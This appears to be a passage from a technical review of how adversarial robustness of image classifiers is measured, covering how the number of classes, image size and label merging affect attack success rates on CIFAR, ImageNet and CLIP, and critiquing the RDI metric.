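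Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 models, including some defended by feature denoising and logit pairing, with both untargeted and random-target attacks. They found that which of two defences did better against the same attack could depend on the perturbation budget or the number of attack rounds, so they plot accuracy over a range of both instead of ranking the models at a single setting. They calculate success rates over all images for targeted attacks but only over correctly classified images for untargeted attacks, so a gap between the two rates doesn't come from the attacker's goal alone.

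No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank the same networks under untargeted, random-target and far-targeted attacks. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) attacks superclasses and classes separately, but only on one VGG-16 system with eight superclasses. In one example, the attack changes the prediction from "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from a car to the person inside.

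In their 2026 study of CLIP, Dong and colleagues altered images to cause superclass errors and found that, on three models hardened against ordinary attacks, the same images often caused errors in the exact class too, especially at larger budgets. This shows that an attack aimed at one kind of error can cause another, but not how many exact-class errors it misses that a direct attack would find. The reversals described above all come from networks tested between 2019 and 2021, and nobody seems to have checked whether the rankings of today's much more robust networks would also reverse.

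## How the number of classes changes each measure

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have different numbers of classes, K, and each score responds to K in its own way. Two imaginary situations show how much this matters. In one, a perfect attacker can push every image into exactly five wrong classes, however many the benchmark has. In the other, the attacker can reach each wrong class with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. An untargeted attack then fails only if all K − 1 wrong classes are out of reach, so its success rate is

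1 − 0.99ᴷ⁻¹.

| Situation | Score | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reachable classes | Random-target success | 55.6% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Five reachable classes | Untargeted success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each class reachable with probability 1% | Random-target success | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each class reachable with probability 1% | Untargeted success | 8.6% | 63.0% | over 99.9% |

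If an attack can push each image into exactly five wrong classes, an untargeted attack succeeds on every image, whether the classifier has ten classes or a thousand. But if the target class is chosen at random from the wrong classes, the attack succeeds about 56% of the time with ten classes and 0.5% with a thousand, which makes the larger classifier look about 110 times safer. The pattern is different if the attack has an independent 1% chance of reaching each wrong class. The random-target success rate is then 1% for both classifiers, while the untargeted success rate rises from about 9% with ten classes to almost 100% with a thousand.

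Far errors, like untargeted errors, become more likely as the number of classes K grows. Suppose every superclass has five classes and each wrong class is reachable with probability 1%, independently of the others. A near miss is then possible on 3.9% of images at any K, because each image has four wrong classes in its superclass. A far error is possible on 4.9% of images with 10 classes, 61.5% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000. Hardest-target success falls as K grows. Even if each wrong class were reachable with probability 99%, hardest-target success would drop from 91.4% with 10 classes to 37.0% with 100 and under 0.1% with 1,000.

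### Why related classes are not independent

An attacker who can get a husky image classified as "malamute" can probably get it classified as "Eskimo dog" too. Suppose the 999 wrong classes form 111 groups of nine, and an attacker can reach either every class in a group or none of them. If each class has a 1% chance of being reachable, random-target success is 1% with or without the grouping. Untargeted success is over 99.9% if all 999 classes are independent, but 67.2% if only the groups are.

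Some images are also easier to attack than others. If the attacker can reach each wrong class with a probability of 10% on one image in ten, and no wrong class on the rest, random-target success is again 1%, but untargeted success cannot exceed 10%. In general, if random-target success is p, untargeted success can be anything from p to (K − 1)p, capped at 100%. For p = 1%, the range is 1% to 9% with ten classes and 1% to 100% with a thousand.

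The independence assumption can fail badly, as the ImageNet results of Qin and colleagues show. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, random-target attacks on their LLR network succeeded 0.4% of the time. If success against each target class were independent, an untargeted attack would succeed on about 98% of images, but it made only about 35% of the network's correct answers wrong.

Some classes also attract far more errors than others. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that applies an optimised filter to ImageNet images. On a ResNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen", whereas an even spread would give each class 0.1%. When the attack could distort images more, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%. A filter probably leaves a similar texture on many images, so PGD may spread its errors across more classes.

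*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) argues that unrelated classes can together reduce robustness. As the number of classes and internal features grows, an image's features become nearly perpendicular to the weight vectors of almost all classes in a standard final layer, and small effects from many unrelated classes add up. Classifying by distance instead improved the robustness of every model tested on CIFAR and ImageNet. This result supports the distance-based rule but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

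### Experiments that vary the number of classes

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), Sun, Zhu and Lin trained ordinary networks on growing subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, adding classes in order of their label numbers. They ran several attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and counted only images the network had classified correctly. On all three datasets, networks with more classes were less robust, though the researchers acknowledge some random variation.

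Adding classes also added training images. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues found that robustness first fell and then rose as the training set grew, so the extra images may explain part of the decline.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of training data. They trained a series of nine MNIST classifiers, from one on the digits 0 and 1 to one on all ten digits, first with all the available images and then with a fixed total of 10,000. In both series, robustness to a single-step attack fell as digits were added. With the fixed total, the number of images per digit dropped from 5,000 to 1,000. With all the images, it stayed roughly constant while the total grew. Neither the total nor the number per digit can therefore explain the trend alone.

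However, adding digits in order also makes the set more confusable. 0 and 1 look very different, while later digits bring pairs such as 3 and 8 or 4 and 9. Li, Fan and colleagues tested similarity separately by training ResNet-50 networks on three datasets of 11 classes each, with 1,000 training images per class:

- photo-editing styles, where the same pictures appear in every class
- ordinary ImageNet classes
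- random noise, where each class has its own range of brightness

The network for editing styles was the least robust and the one for noise was the most robust. Making the brightness ranges overlap reduced robustness. Similarity between classes can therefore change robustness a great deal while the number of classes stays the same.

#### Merging classes before training

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, kept the CIFAR-10 images the same and changed only the labels. They picked one class, say "dog", kept some of the other classes separate and merged the rest into "other". They then adversarially trained networks with 2 to 10 labels and tested them all on whether an image showed a dog. An attack succeeded if it made a network label a dog as something else or label another image as a dog. Changing a cat's label to "truck" didn't count, so the extra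 labels could not add new ways to fail.

They repeated the experiment with 20 random class orders. Going from 10 labels to 6 improved robustness little, but networks with 4 or 2 labels were clearly more robust. For networks trained without adversarial examples, accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly with more labels. Training with finer labels can therefore reduce robustness even when the score excludes the additional errors they make possible. But the experiment stops at 10 labels, and the small difference between 6 and 10 gives little reason to extend the trend to 1,000.

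Qian and colleagues then combined ten yes-or-no networks into one ten-class classifier. With ResNet-18, the combined classifier had a robust accuracy of 44.4% under twenty rounds of PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.2% for a single network. The gain was larger with a small convolutional network, from 30.3% to 33.6%.

None of these three studies used AutoAttack. The results on ordinary networks also depend on the perturbation budget. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on RobustBench to 0.00%, so the number of classes cannot make a difference there.

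*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 20 to 100 classes and finds no notable change in how well the detector spots them. This result doesn't show whether having more classes makes such images easier to create.

#### A black-box comparison with opposite trends

*From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attackers saw only the networks' outputs, and each dataset was represented by 1,000 images that every network had classified correctly. The SimBA attack needed more noise on the two CIFAR benchmarks than on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's classes are densely packed, so a small change can reach a neighbouring class.

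Two other attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, needed less noise on CIFAR, which Juraev and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller images. Image size could also explain the SimBA result. SimBA makes many small changes one after another, and one colour value is a much larger fraction of a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, than of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528. The study changes image size and class count together, so it cannot separate their effects.

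### What else differs between CIFAR and ImageNet

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Usual image size | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Usual L∞ budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,200 |
| Clean accuracy of the most robust RobustBench network | 93.68% | 75.22% | 78.62% |

The two CIFAR benchmarks are easier to compare with each other than with ImageNet, because they share an image size, a perturbation budget and a total number of training images. They still differ in clean accuracy, training images per class and how similar the classes are.

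Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size by keeping the classes fixed and training separate networks on the same images shrunk to several sizes. On a dataset of 30 kinds of food, the attack needed a root-mean-square change of up to 4.5/255 per colour value to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the images at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 1.9/255 at 400 × 400. The total L2 distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 because larger images have more values to change. Larger images therefore look more vulnerable if the budget limits the average change per value, and less vulnerable if it limits the total L2 distance.

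Image size also affects the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. On the food images, the average squared change for a targeted attack was 3.6 times that of an untargeted attack at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400.

A theorem in the same paper suggests that K itself might matter little for targeted attacks. If a classifier divides the space of possible images equally among K classes, the theorem's bound adds an L2 distance of √(ln K / π) for reaching a chosen class, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This distance is 0.86 for 10 classes and 1.48 for 1,000. But the bound is useful only if images are spread fairly evenly through the space, and the paper's measurements show that real image classes occupy tiny parts of it.

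The L∞ budget for ImageNet (4/255) is half the one for CIFAR (8/255), but it still allows a larger L2 change because ImageNet images are larger. The largest L2 change within a budget ε is ε multiplied by the square root of the number of colour values, which is about 1.7 for CIFAR and 6.1 for ImageNet.

### Testing the number of labels with a fixed model

A cleaner test keeps the trained network and the images the same and merges only the labels used for scoring. The evaluator attacks the network again for each set of labels, looking for misclassifications that still count as errors under those labels. As with superclasses, merging labels cannot lower true robust accuracy.

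In a study of superclasses, Ma and colleagues measured robust accuracy before and after merging labels. On their TRADES networks, merging CIFAR-10's ten labels into two raised it from 48.9% to 79.8%, while merging CIFAR-100's 100 labels into 20 raised it only from 26.7% to 30.0%. Both merges divide the number of labels by five, so that reduction alone doesn't explain why the gains differ. A CIFAR-100 image still has 95 wrong original classes outside its superclass, compared with at most six for a CIFAR-10 image. The comparison is approximate because the attacks before and after merging differed and the merged CIFAR-100 test used only 1,000 images. Repeating the merges with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from grouping similar classes.

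The evaluator also has to decide how to merge the outputs. Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 40% for "husky", 35% for "cat" and 25% for "tiger". If the evaluator uses the group of the most probable class, the prediction is "dog". If the evaluator adds up the probabilities in each group, the prediction is "feline", with 60%. Merging classes cannot lower robust accuracy under the first method, but it can under the second.

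#### Changing the label list

CLIP scores an image against the text for each class separately, so adding labels requires no retraining. As *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) explains, softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Adding "toaster" to the list changes the probabilities but not the scores for "husky" and "wolf". A husky image altered to score higher for "wolf" than for "husky" is therefore still misclassified, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the list grows. Measured robust accuracy could still rise if a longer list made the attack miss more errors.

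An evaluator could add the names of 90 unrelated objects to a list of ten class names, then add 90 dog breed names to the same ten instead. The difference between the two results would show the effect of similarity at the same K. This comparison would not measure the effect Qian and colleagues found, which comes from training with more labels.

*CLIPure* (2025) tests CLIP under AutoAttack on 13 datasets, but the datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Even on unaltered images, accuracy doesn't always fall as the number of classes rises. CLIP scores 77.9% on 196 car models but 52.0% on two classes of tissue images, which is barely better than guessing. The superclass test by Dong, Zhang and colleagues is better controlled because it uses the same images throughout, but it changes the wording of the labels as well as their number.

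### Corrections for comparing datasets

The table applies two simple corrections to the highest RobustBench scores.

| Benchmark | Robust accuracy | Divided by clean accuracy | Rescaled so that 1/K counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 56.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 75.9% | 59.6% |

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy narrows the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 31 points to 22. But the images a network classifies correctly before the attack may not be equally difficult on both benchmarks and, as described earlier, a network with low clean accuracy can score better on this ratio than one with higher robust accuracy.

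The last column measures the excess over chance:

(robust accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

A classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images are cats and no attack can change its answer. Correcting for chance gives this classifier a score of zero but hardly changes the comparison between good classifiers. The correction also makes the score negative when accuracy is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This affects many undefended networks, because strong attacks often reduce their accuracy to 0%.

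Random-target success should instead be multiplied by K − 1, which gives the average number of reachable classes. In the first imaginary situation, that number is five at every K. In the situation with 1% chances, it is 0.09, 0.99 and 9.99, correctly reflecting that the attacker has more options on the larger benchmarks. But a hundred reachable dog breeds still count as much as a hundred unrelated objects. For near-miss shares, the chance level also has to reflect the size of each superclass, as described earlier.

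**Matched superclasses.** An evaluator could choose 100 ImageNet classes in 20 groups of five, like those of CIFAR-100, and ignore the network's other outputs. Each image would then have four wrong classes inside its superclass and 95 outside on both benchmarks. This equalises K and the chance level of a near miss, but five dog breeds may still be much more alike than five kinds of tree. The choice of groups can matter even when there are only two. When Qian and colleagues trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups, animals and objects were much harder to confuse than the first five classes and the last five. The latter split separates cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks. Even with matched groups, the benchmarks would still differ in image size, budget and training data.

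### RDI, a score without attacks

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose a score that needs only unaltered images. They sort the images by predicted class and compare the networks' feature vectors, which have one number per class. IntraD is the average distance from an image to the centre of its class, and InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is

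RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD),

which lies between −1 and 1. If InterD is 10 and IntraD is 6, RDI is 0.4. A higher value means tighter and better separated classes, which should make images harder to push across a boundary.

On five image datasets with 10 to 200 classes, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. It took about a thirtieth as long as a PGD evaluation. It could therefore be a quick first check on ordinary networks within a dataset.

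Those results do not show that RDI values are comparable across datasets. A vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet had a lower RDI than MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 (0.36 compared with 0.39) but a much higher accuracy under attack (25.4% compared with 8.9%). The accuracies are not comparable either, because the nominal budget was 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

RDI also depends directly on K. Suppose a model's outputs average 20 for an image's correct class and 0 for every other class, and each output varies with a standard deviation of 1. InterD stays between 19 and 20 at any K, but IntraD is about √K because the variation adds up over more outputs. RDI therefore falls from about 0.83 with 10 classes to 0.50 with 100 and −0.37 with 1,000. Yet the average gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output shrinks only from about 18.5 to 16.8. Song and colleagues attribute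 the lower RDI values on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to less distinct class boundaries, but some of the drop may come directly from the larger number of classes.

A defence can also raise RDI without becoming more robust. If it replaces its outputs with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, IntraD becomes zero and RDI becomes 1. The predicted label for every possible image stays the same, so an attacker can still cause the same errors.
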